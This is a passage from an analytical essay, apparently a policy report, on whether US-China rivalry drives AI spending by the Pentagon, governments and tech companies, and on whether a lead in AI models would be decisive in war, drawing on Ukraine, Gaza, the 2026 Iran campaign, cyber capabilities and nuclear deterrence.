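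That September, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence put the Soviet force at just 10 to 25 launchers. The gap was in America's favour, but the United States kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with Polaris. The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness. By 1972 it had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles, more than the United States.

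Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The American mistake about those plans doesn't explain the whole build-up, since the Soviet Union would have built some missiles anyway, and its humiliation over Cuba gave it another reason to build more. But the Americans discovered their mistake within about four years and still did not reverse the programmes it had helped to speed up. A similar mistake about AI could take longer to discover, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what the models inside it can do.

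## Does the rivalry drive the investment?

The mistake about Soviet missiles was expensive because the American government was itself buying missiles. In AI, armed forces buy drones and military software, governments subsidise chips and electricity, and companies build data centres. The companies spend by far the most. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than fifty times as much in 2026 as the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems that year. So even if the rivalry explained all military spending on AI, it could still explain little of the total.

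### What the Pentagon asked for

The $5 billion estimate behind Scharre's verdict is for 2020, and later figures count different things. The closest is the Pentagon's 2026 request of $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, which is 1.4 percent of the $961.6 billion that MeriTalk reports for the whole department. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) shows how hard such a total is to pin down. Most of the money was for vehicles. A defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* put aircraft at $9.4 billion and the software that runs all these systems at $1.2 billion.

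The request for fiscal 2027, the year that began in October 2026, was far larger. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) requested $53.6 billion for drones and defences against drones, plus $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) adds $46 billion for government-owned AI computing, $2.4 billion for classified AI work and $500 million for smaller AI projects.

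| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of Pentagon budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development (outside estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 request | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion | 1.4% |
| 2027 request | Drones, counter-drone defences and other autonomous systems | $74.2 billion | 5.1% |
| 2027 request | The same, plus AI computing and other AI projects | $123.1 billion | 8.5% |

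The 2027 request is up to $110 billion above the 2026 figure, enough to raise the whole military budget by nearly 11 percent in one year. The true increase is smaller because the 2026 figure leaves out AI computing. Even so, if Congress had approved the request in full, Scharre could no longer have argued that military AI was too small to matter.

There are good reasons to discount the increase, though. The department calls the drone money a "multi-year investment", and $53.6 billion spread over five years would be about $11 billion a year. Some of the increase is also spending that used to appear elsewhere in the budget. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all the department's work on unmanned systems under the office in charge, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The office's budget would go from $225.9 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion in 2027. Bloomberg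 Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this appears to be the largest one-year boost for any defence programme or office.

Much of the drone money would not buy AI either. About $14.4 billion would go to defenses against drones and $13.5 billion to logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers. Software that lets autonomous systems work together would get $4.5 billion.

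### What Congress is likely to pay for

Only $1 billion of the group's $54.6 billion was in the Pentagon's base budget request, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest, like the AI computing money, depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority.

By early December 2026 that bill looked dead. Trump insisted his defence total "cannot be cut!", but Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* described reconciliation as apparently at a dead end. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion* then reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had said reconciliation was no longer the path for the following year and that the administration would look for "different vehicles".

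The Senate Appropriations Committee's own bill provides much less, with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If Congress passed that and kept all $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems, autonomy would get about $27 billion, or 2.4 percent of an ordinary budget of $1.1 trillion. That is double the 2026 request for autonomy, but the increase would raise total military spending by only 1.3 percent.

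Wallace's test is about total military spending, and its result also depends on reconciliation. The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion and called this an increase of about 42 percent, which implies a 2026 budget of roughly $1.02 trillion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) splits the request into $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, which Congress approves every year, and $350 billion of mandatory money. If Congress passes only the discretionary part, the budget grows by about 8 percent, or perhaps 5 percent after inflation. That is close to the historical average, so Scharre's verdict still holds for the money Congress is likely to approve.

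### How much of it is about China

In an arms race, the rivalry also has to drive the spending, and the Pentagon has plenty of other reasons to want more money. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* lists deterring China as the second of three priorities, after defending the homeland. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China first among America's adversaries but also lists Russia, Iran and North Korea. It adds that American military operations in 2026 showed how few munitions the country had in stock. The Pentagon says its drone plans build on the lessons of recent conflicts, and the United States would probably want far more drones after watching the war in Ukraine, whatever China did.

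China looks more important to the Pentagon's request for nearly $30 billion for AI supercomputers and related infrastructure. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that a Pentagon official defending the request cited the White House's AI Action Plan, which is titled "Winning the Race". But the reason given in the budget document itself is that buying clusters of chips piecemeal is inefficient.

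Domestic politics also matters. In its slides, the department promises that the budget will create hundreds of thousands of jobs. The Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* quotes Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds defence, as saying that Trump had "thought of the highest number he could fathom and then tweeted it". Coons is a political opponent, but he is describing the kind of domestic cause that Wallace's definition excludes.

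### What the Chinese military spends

China publishes a total defence budget but no figure for military AI. The best-known outside estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which examined 343 AI contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had made public in 2020. The center estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about 0.9 percent of China's official defence budget and slightly above the American share at the time. The true figure was probably higher, since public contracts exclude secret purchases, and it has surely grown since.

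Even a large increase in the PLA's AI spending would not make China's total military spending grow abnormally fast. A tenfold rise over six years, to $16 billion, would have added only about one percentage point a year to the growth of the official budget.

China's announced military budget has recently grown about 7 percent a year, faster than the historical average for major powers but below Wallace's 10 percent. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China spends 40 to 90 percent more than it announces. But hidden spending affects the test only if it grows faster than the published part. For total growth to reach 10 percent a year, the hidden part would have to grow roughly 13 to 18 percent a year. That is possible, and outsiders could easily miss it, but nobody has shown that it is happening.

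Wallace multiplied the two sides' spending growth rates. With China at 7 percent, the ordinary American budget gives a score of about 56 before adjusting for inflation, compared with 144 in his example of two states each growing at 12 percent. The full American request would give 294, but he also smoothed spending over several years, so a single surge would count for less. If Congress found another way to provide the money and kept doing so, the United States would pass his threshold for abnormal growth. The two countries would be in an arms race by his definition only if China passed it too.

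### Subsidies, land and permits

The US government supports AI mostly in ways that cost it little cash. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and the Energy Department offered land for them at four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company as grants. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, which gives government scientists AI tools and access to the national laboratories' computers and data.

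Some of the most valuable support for AI investment comes from a general tax break. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. A company that spends $100 billion on servers can cut that year's federal tax by up to $21 billion, although it gives up the deductions it would have taken later. Factories and airlines get the same deduction, so it would be odd to count it as spending on a race with China.

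The Pentagon sought to go further in its 2027 request, asking for $20 billion to back loans to strategically important companies and $1 billion to start a fund that could take stakes in businesses, including makers of AI hardware. Both items were part of the stalled reconciliation plan.

Chinese support is more direct. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. A separate national fund for AI companies began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Several cities also give small companies vouchers that cover part of their computing bills. The totals can mislead because these funds invest over many years, and some of the money comes from state banks that expect a return.

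China's motives are also mixed. Beijing would want its AI Plus plan for growth even without the rivalry. The chip fund is more closely tied to the rivalry, since its main purpose is to reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

### Did the chip controls raise Chinese spending?

China was already funding alternatives to foreign chips before the American export controls of October 2022. Its first chip fund came eight years earlier, and in 2015 the government's "Made in China 2025" plan set targets for replacing foreign components. Phenomenal World's claim that the controls spurred Chinese innovation is still plausible, because a company that can no longer count on Nvidia has a strong reason to pay for an alternative.

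The sizes of the three funds give a very rough idea of how much difference the controls made. The second was 1.47 times as large as the first. If the third had grown by the same factor, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. It was 344 billion, so the extra is about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion), or 13 percent of the fund. Three funds are too few to establish a trend. The second also followed American sanctions on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, so part of the apparent trend may already be a response to the United States.

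The fund's size does not include all the costs of the controls. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several Chinese provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips. These chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same work, and companies had complained about the cost. However, Beijing had been telling companies not to buy some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed, so not all of that subsidy results from American policy.

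The controls can also reduce spending. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than it had planned, because it could not get enough AI chips. When a Chinese company buys from Huawei because it cannot buy from Nvidia, total investment may not rise.

American export controls probably raised Chinese state spending on chips while holding down private spending on data centres, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Loosening them might therefore increase Chinese AI investment in the short run, even if it made the Chinese government less worried about self-sufficiency.

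### Why the companies are spending

After first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026, which Tom's Hardware put at 77 percent more than their $410 billion in 2025. Plans have since risen at some of the companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the October total at $720 billion to $740 billion:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
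|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

These figures include warehouses and ordinary computing, so they overstate AI investment somewhat. At Amazon, for example, most but not all of the money is for its cloud business. Scharre noted in 2021 that counting private money makes AI spending look much larger but makes the word "arms" in "arms race" even less accurate, because most of the money does not go into weapons.

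Chinese companies plan to spend far less. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and it later said it would spend more. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. The four American companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about four times Alibaba's original three-year plan.

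A gap that wide casts doubt on the idea that American companies are spending mainly to stay ahead of China, since they could presumably do that for a good deal less. Competition among themselves explains the sums much better, because each has an American rival spending on the same scale. The extra chips may be what keeps America ahead, but that would be an effect of the spending, and the companies could be spending for other reasons.

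The largest investors in AI give their shareholders commercial reasons for the spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" on the company's third-quarter call. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Meta says its new Muse app is expensive to run, but that it can cut the cost to less than a tenth within a year and eventually make large profits. Fitzgerald also counts mentions of superintelligence, and found none from Amazon or Google that quarter. Counting mentions is a crude measure, but these companies do not present their spending as a national project like the Manhattan Project.

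Customers are buying cloud services. Sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48 percent to $33.2 billion in the quarter ending in September, and sales at Google's cloud division more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Microsoft's 2026 spending plan, by comparison, is about $42 billion a quarter. Azure's sales are an imperfect measure of what AI earns, because they include services other than AI and part of the demand comes from laboratories such as OpenAI that pay with investors' money.

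Companies also invest out of fear, though mostly of each other and of the technology. Google has put more AI into its search engine to keep people from leaving for chatbots, and The Business Times says this has made search less profitable. A company in that position may invest even when the return looks poor, because its main business would otherwise shrink. This competition would continue even if China stopped working on AI.

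Shareholders are becoming less patient. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day after its October results. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down 70 percent in a year. Yet they expect to spend more in 2027, when the large cloud companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article reports that four of them and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months to help fund their spending. Lenders and shareholders expect a financial return, and an American victory over China would not by itself provide one.

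Executives have a reason to leave China out of their calls with investors, who want to hear about returns and might sue over misleading statements. So their silence does not prove that they aren't thinking about China. But it would be strange for a company to invest $200 billion mainly for national security and never tell its shareholders.

### What happened after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was a rough test of these explanations. A Chinese laboratory had come close to matching the best American models, apparently at low cost. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of its chips.

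The four companies did not cut back. Within two weeks, they had announced plans for about $320 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, and they spent $410 billion, 28 percent more than planned.

We would expect this if rivalry drives investment, because the rival had come closer, but we would also expect it if the motive is commercial. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the news by citing the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Similarly, if AI becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that companies need more data centres.

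The timing slightly favours the commercial explanation. Microsoft had announced $80 billion for its financial year on 3 January, before R1 came out, and Meta announced up to $65 billion three days before the market fell. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did bring up DeepSeek on an earnings call that month. Defending a strategy Meta already had, he told investors it was important for America's national advantage that the world's standard open-source AI should be American.

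The DeepSeek shock seems to have mattered more in Washington. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and companies soon began citing it when they asked the government for help.

### What the China argument buys

Companies mention China far more often to officials than to shareholders. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted material. It warned that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones could not. In October it asked for a tax credit to be widened to cover data centres and servers. It also urged the country to build 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51.

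China leads the US in building power plants, which would matter to anyone planning a data centre. But OpenAI would want cheap electricity and lower taxes even if China did not exist. The rivalry gives officials a public reason to grant requests that might otherwise look like favours to rich companies.

Invoking the race with China has worked fairly well as a way to win favourable AI policy. The Action Plan promised faster permits for data centres, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws, arguing that the country was in a race with its adversaries. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, despite supporters' argument that state rules would help China win.

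### How much the rivalry explains

Nobody has measured how much less the two countries would invest in AI without each other, but a rough calculation for the United States in 2026 shows which numbers matter. Suppose the rivalry explains all $13.4 billion of the Pentagon's request for autonomous systems, which overstates its effect, and another $20 billion of state support, which is an invented figure. Suppose it also accounts for 5 percent of the four companies' $730 billion in spending, through faster permits and lighter rules. The rivalry then explains about $70 billion, or 9 percent of the total. If it accounts for 15 percent of the companies' spending, its share of the total rises to just under a fifth. If it accounts for none, the share is about 4 percent.

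The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how much the rivalry affects private American companies. Given what they tell investors, and how much more they spend than their Chinese competitors, a tenth seems a better guess than a half for the share of investment that the rivalry drives. That share would rise if Congress funded the whole 2027 military request, but $123 billion would still be about 11 percent of the total in a year when the four companies spent $1 trillion. The share is probably higher in China, because the state pays for more of the investment and much of its money goes to replacing American chips.

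In the United States, the rivalry seems to affect investment mainly by removing obstacles. It helps companies get land, power and permits, and it gives politicians a reason to reject rules that would slow companies down. A president who announced that the race was over would therefore not reduce spending much. Refusing to accept competition with China as a reason to reject regulation might do more, because regulators could then impose limits that companies now avoid.

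Better data could narrow the range. The Pentagon could publish an AI spending total every year using the same definition, so that a figure for research in one year is no longer compared with a figure for drones in another. Outside researchers could update the count of PLA contracts, where the PLA still publishes them. Company board papers would be the best evidence, because they would show whether directors who approved a data centre were thinking about China or about a domestic competitor, but they rarely become public except in lawsuits.

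Changes in relations between the two countries offer another test. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, and Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about AI. If fear of China were keeping investment high, some of the companies might have trimmed their plans. Of the four, only Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure when they reported in October, by $5 billion, because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity. The test is weak, since neither government had agreed to slow anything down. A binding agreement or a large change in the chip controls would be a much better one.

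## Would a lead in AI decide a war?

When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, he could mean at least three things:

- AI gives an advantage to the side that uses it well.
- A lead of a few months in frontier models gives a country a military advantage it can use.
- The first country to build superintelligence can impose its will on all the others.

How much a country would lose militarily by slowing down depends on which of these is true. If using AI well matters most, an army loses little when labs train new models more slowly, because it is still learning to use the models it has. If an army can exploit a lead of a few months in war, slowing down puts it at a real disadvantage. And if superintelligence is decisive, the country that comes second could lose its independence. Recent wars provide plenty of evidence about how armies use AI, a little about frontier models and none about superintelligence.

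### Ukraine

Drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to a former defence minister quoted in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). A person steers most of these drones by radio, so the figure does not measure the use of AI.

AI helps mainly at the end of a drone's flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Software that has locked on to a target can finish the approach without a pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by a Washington think tank, found that this raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with people who use or make the drones and may be optimistic, but even half that improvement would matter a lot.

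None of this required a frontier model. Ukrainian companies train small models on small amounts of data so that they can run on cheap chips. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* mentions a guidance module that sells for $50 to $100. A country whose best language model was a year behind could also build such a module.

Russia has also kept up. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* says its army has built the war's lessons in reconnaissance and targeting into how it operates. A CSIS researcher found no fully autonomous weapons in the war in early 2025, but The AI Policy Podcast describes a later report in which the same researcher claims Russia has probably used one in combat. By May 2026, Ukraine could send hundreds of its Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and let AI guide them to the targets they found there,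 according to a weapons expert in Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026).

Some answers to jamming need no AI. Since 2024 the Russian and Ukrainian armies have both flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that what matters most is how well an army's software connects its sensors, weapons and commanders, not how good each weapon is. In Ukraine, then, organisation has made more difference than having the better AI model, although cheap guidance software clearly helped.

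The war also gives little support to the idea that such advantages are decisive. Scharre told Rodriguez that drones seem to make the front more static, because neither side can gather troops for an attack without being seen. One analyst quoted by Teslova says the war is not a stalemate, because Ukraine's drones are pushing Russian supply lines back. That would be useful, but progress is still slow after more than four years of war.

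### Gaza

Israel uses AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to combine intelligence and recommend targets, but how it used them in Gaza is disputed. The best-known account, Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) in +972 Magazine, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, although they knew roughly one in ten was wrong. At that speed, one person could approve the whole list in about five working weeks. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

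If the officers are right, their commanders' decision about how much checking to require mattered more than the model's quality. A more accurate system would have reduced mistakes, but so would spending longer on each name. Fast targeting did not bring a quick victory, since the fighting lasted about two years even though Hamas had nothing comparable. Because only one side had such a system, the war is not evidence of what happens when both sides have advanced AI.

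### Iran

The American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a better test because it involved a frontier model. American forces chose targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines hundreds of intelligence sources. Anthropic's Claude ran inside it as an extra layer of reasoning, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations says AI was also used as a weapon in the shorter war of June 2025, but American officials have said far more about its use in 2026.

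By their account, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day and more than 13,000 in 38 days. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven and a related data system had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time needed to coordinate targeting fell from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps, but nobody outside the government can check either figure. The head of Air Force special operations said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, and that this had saved "a lot of aircraft" (Air Force Times, 2026).

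Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign against Iran, says it achieved its military objectives in under forty days. But nine months after the campaign began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly warned Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted.

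Hitting targets faster also uses up missiles faster. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerate how much AI mattered in the campaign. He adds that AI helped the United States run down some of its missile stocks alarmingly quickly. Defending against Iran's missiles and drones drained others. KQ2 cites a CSIS estimate that American forces fired more than 60 percent of their key Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) reports CSIS's conclusion that the shortage does not limit current operations but leaves the United States much less prepared for a future war. A war with China would need many of the same weapons.

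On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, which draws on American press reports, says that preliminary findings attributed the strike to outdated coordinates. A better model might have caught the error if someone had asked it to check, since public satellite images showed that the building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces tried out early versions of Maven.

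Maven's history also suggests that organisation was the harder part. Stanley draws the same lesson, writing that the world's best vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow". The Pentagon started the project in 2017, and the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the system in August 2020, without much success. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that two years later, 20 of the corps's people could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By then, engineers and soldiers had rebuilt the process around the software.

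The Pentagon also seems to think it can change models without losing what makes Maven useful. After it fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, it named Google, xAI and OpenAI as possible replacements, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). If several companies' models would work, a lead of a few months is probably not decisive for this kind of work. However, Iran was much weaker than the United States before either side had any AI, so the war provides little evidence of how much such a lead would matter against China.

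### Why invention is not enough

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a country's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the armed forces have to change. The need for change helps explain why good technology often goes underused until organisations adapt. Aircraft carriers were expensive, and navies built around battleships had to retrain their crews and promote a new kind of officer to use them. Britain pioneered the carrier, but the United States and Japan used it more effectively. Nuclear weapons were also expensive but required less reorganisation.

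Training a frontier AI model is very expensive, but using one is fairly cheap, and a guidance module for a drone costs less than a pair of boots. Most armies will therefore be able to afford AI, and they will differ mainly in how well they reorganise to use it.

Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the world in chemistry around 1900, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and mass production through far more of its industry. It could do this because it trained many ordinary engineers, not because it had the best scientists. Ding expects the same of AI, so a broad base of people who can apply it would be more valuable than a small lead at the frontier.

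Slow adoption can easily cancel a lead in invention. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and the American military takes five years to make full use of a new model, which was Scharre's charitable estimate. If the PLA took four years, it would field each generation of AI six months before the Americans.

Adoption may be getting faster, though. Stanley reports that the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models has more than 1.2 million users and has deployed over 60,000 AI agents. Software can reach a headquarters in a day, while an aircraft carrier takes years to build. But having many users does not mean that a military fights differently. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied how AI could help resupply artillery and plan air operations, and found that the main obstacle was access to data, which individual units keep in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets. An artillery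 unit that finds targets faster also runs out of ammunition sooner, and a better model would not solve that supply problem without the data.

### What the Chinese military expects

China's armed forces expect AI to change war a great deal. Their doctrine describes three stages of modernisation: mechanisation, "informatization" (connecting forces with computers and networks) and "intelligentization", in which AI helps to run the whole system. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Chinese strategists see modern war as a contest between systems, so they want AI to find the weak points that an enemy's forces depend on, such as a command post or a data link, and help strike them quickly, which is similar to what Maven does.

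Chinese writers are much less confident that the PLA is ready. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found concerns about poor data, weak networks and sensors, inadequate testing, and systems that commanders could not trust or that an enemy could hack. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. The PLA's press has also complained for years about the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

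The Chinese experts may exaggerate the obstacles to get money for solving them, and most of their articles are older than today's models. China is also finding ways round some of the obstacles. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that battlefield data from Ukraine is being used to train Chinese and Russian models. Still, the obstacles the experts describe are mostly about adoption, and none would disappear if a Chinese laboratory overtook OpenAI.

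### Where a few months could matter

The case that a lead in frontier models would matter in a war is strongest for cyberwarfare, because an attack needs no new factories and hardly any new equipment. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that the best ones could carry out long attacks on simulated networks where earlier models had failed. Simulated networks are usually easier targets than real ones because no security team is fighting back, but the institute also found that the models' abilities were growing faster than its earlier trend had implied.

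Ferguson writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Anthropic expected others to match it within six to eighteen months. For at least six months, then, Americans had a tool for breaking into computers that China did not have.

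An attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and fix all of them. A country with a tool for finding such flaws could try to blind its enemy's air defences or disrupt its supplies in the first hours of a war. This is the kind of specific advantage Bauschard asks for when he says a lead matters only if it works reliably, at scale and against the other side's countermeasures.

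There are two reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would decide a war. First, computer systems can recover. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the Ukrainians found other ways to communicate and fought on. Second, the side with the lead can also use its model for defence. Anthropic, for example, gave more than 50 organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. A slowdown would therefore leave the United States less time to repair its systems as well as less time to attack, and the lost repair time may be the better argument against slowing down in this area.

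AI could also give a country better weapons by speeding up research. So far the public evidence for this comes from mathematics, software and biology rather than finished weapons. Design is also only part of the work. Suppose a new missile takes two years to design and another eight for testing, manufacture and training. If AI made design ten times as fast, the missile would still take more than eight years. The Pentagon hopes to shorten other steps too, for example with Ender's Foundry, a simulator for developing new tactics. The gains should come soonest in drone software, which an army can update in the field. A lead of a few months could be useful there, at least until the enemy captured a drone or adapted to it.

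### Superintelligence and nuclear weapons

To be decisive in the way Aschenbrenner imagined, superintelligence would probably have to find the submarines and mobile launchers on which China and Russia hide some of their nuclear missiles. AI might help by searching huge numbers of satellite images and sonar recordings for patterns that people miss. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces harder to hide.

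But an attacker would have to find almost all of them. If an attack had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden missiles, five would survive on average, enough to destroy several cities. To have even a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one, assuming that the strikes succeed or fail independently. The attacker would also have to hit them all at nearly the same moment, and could not rehearse the attack on the real target.

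In the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses as his model of technological dominance, coalition aircraft spent weeks looking for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. Sensors are far better now, but so are decoys, and AI can also help the side that is hiding. More intelligence cannot make up for missing data. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so even a superintelligence would need sensors close enough to detect a submarine.

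A frightened government could also prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack. That would make a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely. Superintelligence might still overcome these measures, perhaps by disabling the enemy's command network.

Production also limits what any lead in AI can achieve, even a lead in superintelligence. A perfect design for an interceptor is useless until someone builds thousands of them. Stanley calls it a "losing equation" to fire a missile worth millions at a $20,000 drone, and he wants the Pentagon to copy Ukraine, which makes millions of cheap drones a year. China has the advantage here because it dominates the manufacture of small drones and their parts. According to CSIS, it has banned the sale of key components to Ukraine. The computers that run AI are also vulnerable to attack. Early in the war of 2026, Iran attacked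 commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Ferguson compares the months when only America had Mythos to the four years when only America had the atomic bomb. The bomb was a larger advantage than any AI model has given so far, but it did not let Washington control what Moscow did. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although they could not carry atomic bombs, and supplied West Berlin by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. That August, the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

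One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, none of them assembled. Another is that Stalin believed, probably correctly, that Truman would not start an atomic war over Berlin.

Believers in decisive advantage can reply that the bomb may have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe, which would have been a major benefit. They can also argue that a superintelligence able to disarm an enemy without killing millions would be much easier to use than an atomic bomb. The second argument is fair, but it again assumes that disarming a nuclear power is possible. Ferguson adds that Xi may not trust the United States to show the restraint it showed in the 1940s, and could act before the United States uses its lead, most obviously by taking control of Taiwan's chip supply.

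### What would change the answer

The evidence that good use of AI helps an army is already strong. A lead of a few months looks usable in cyberwarfare and not yet anywhere else, while the case for decisive superintelligence is still almost entirely theoretical. Some observations would change this:

| Claim | More convincing if | Less convincing if |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI well gives an advantage | Units with similar weapons fight much better after they reorganise around AI | Cheap countermeasures keep cancelling the gains |
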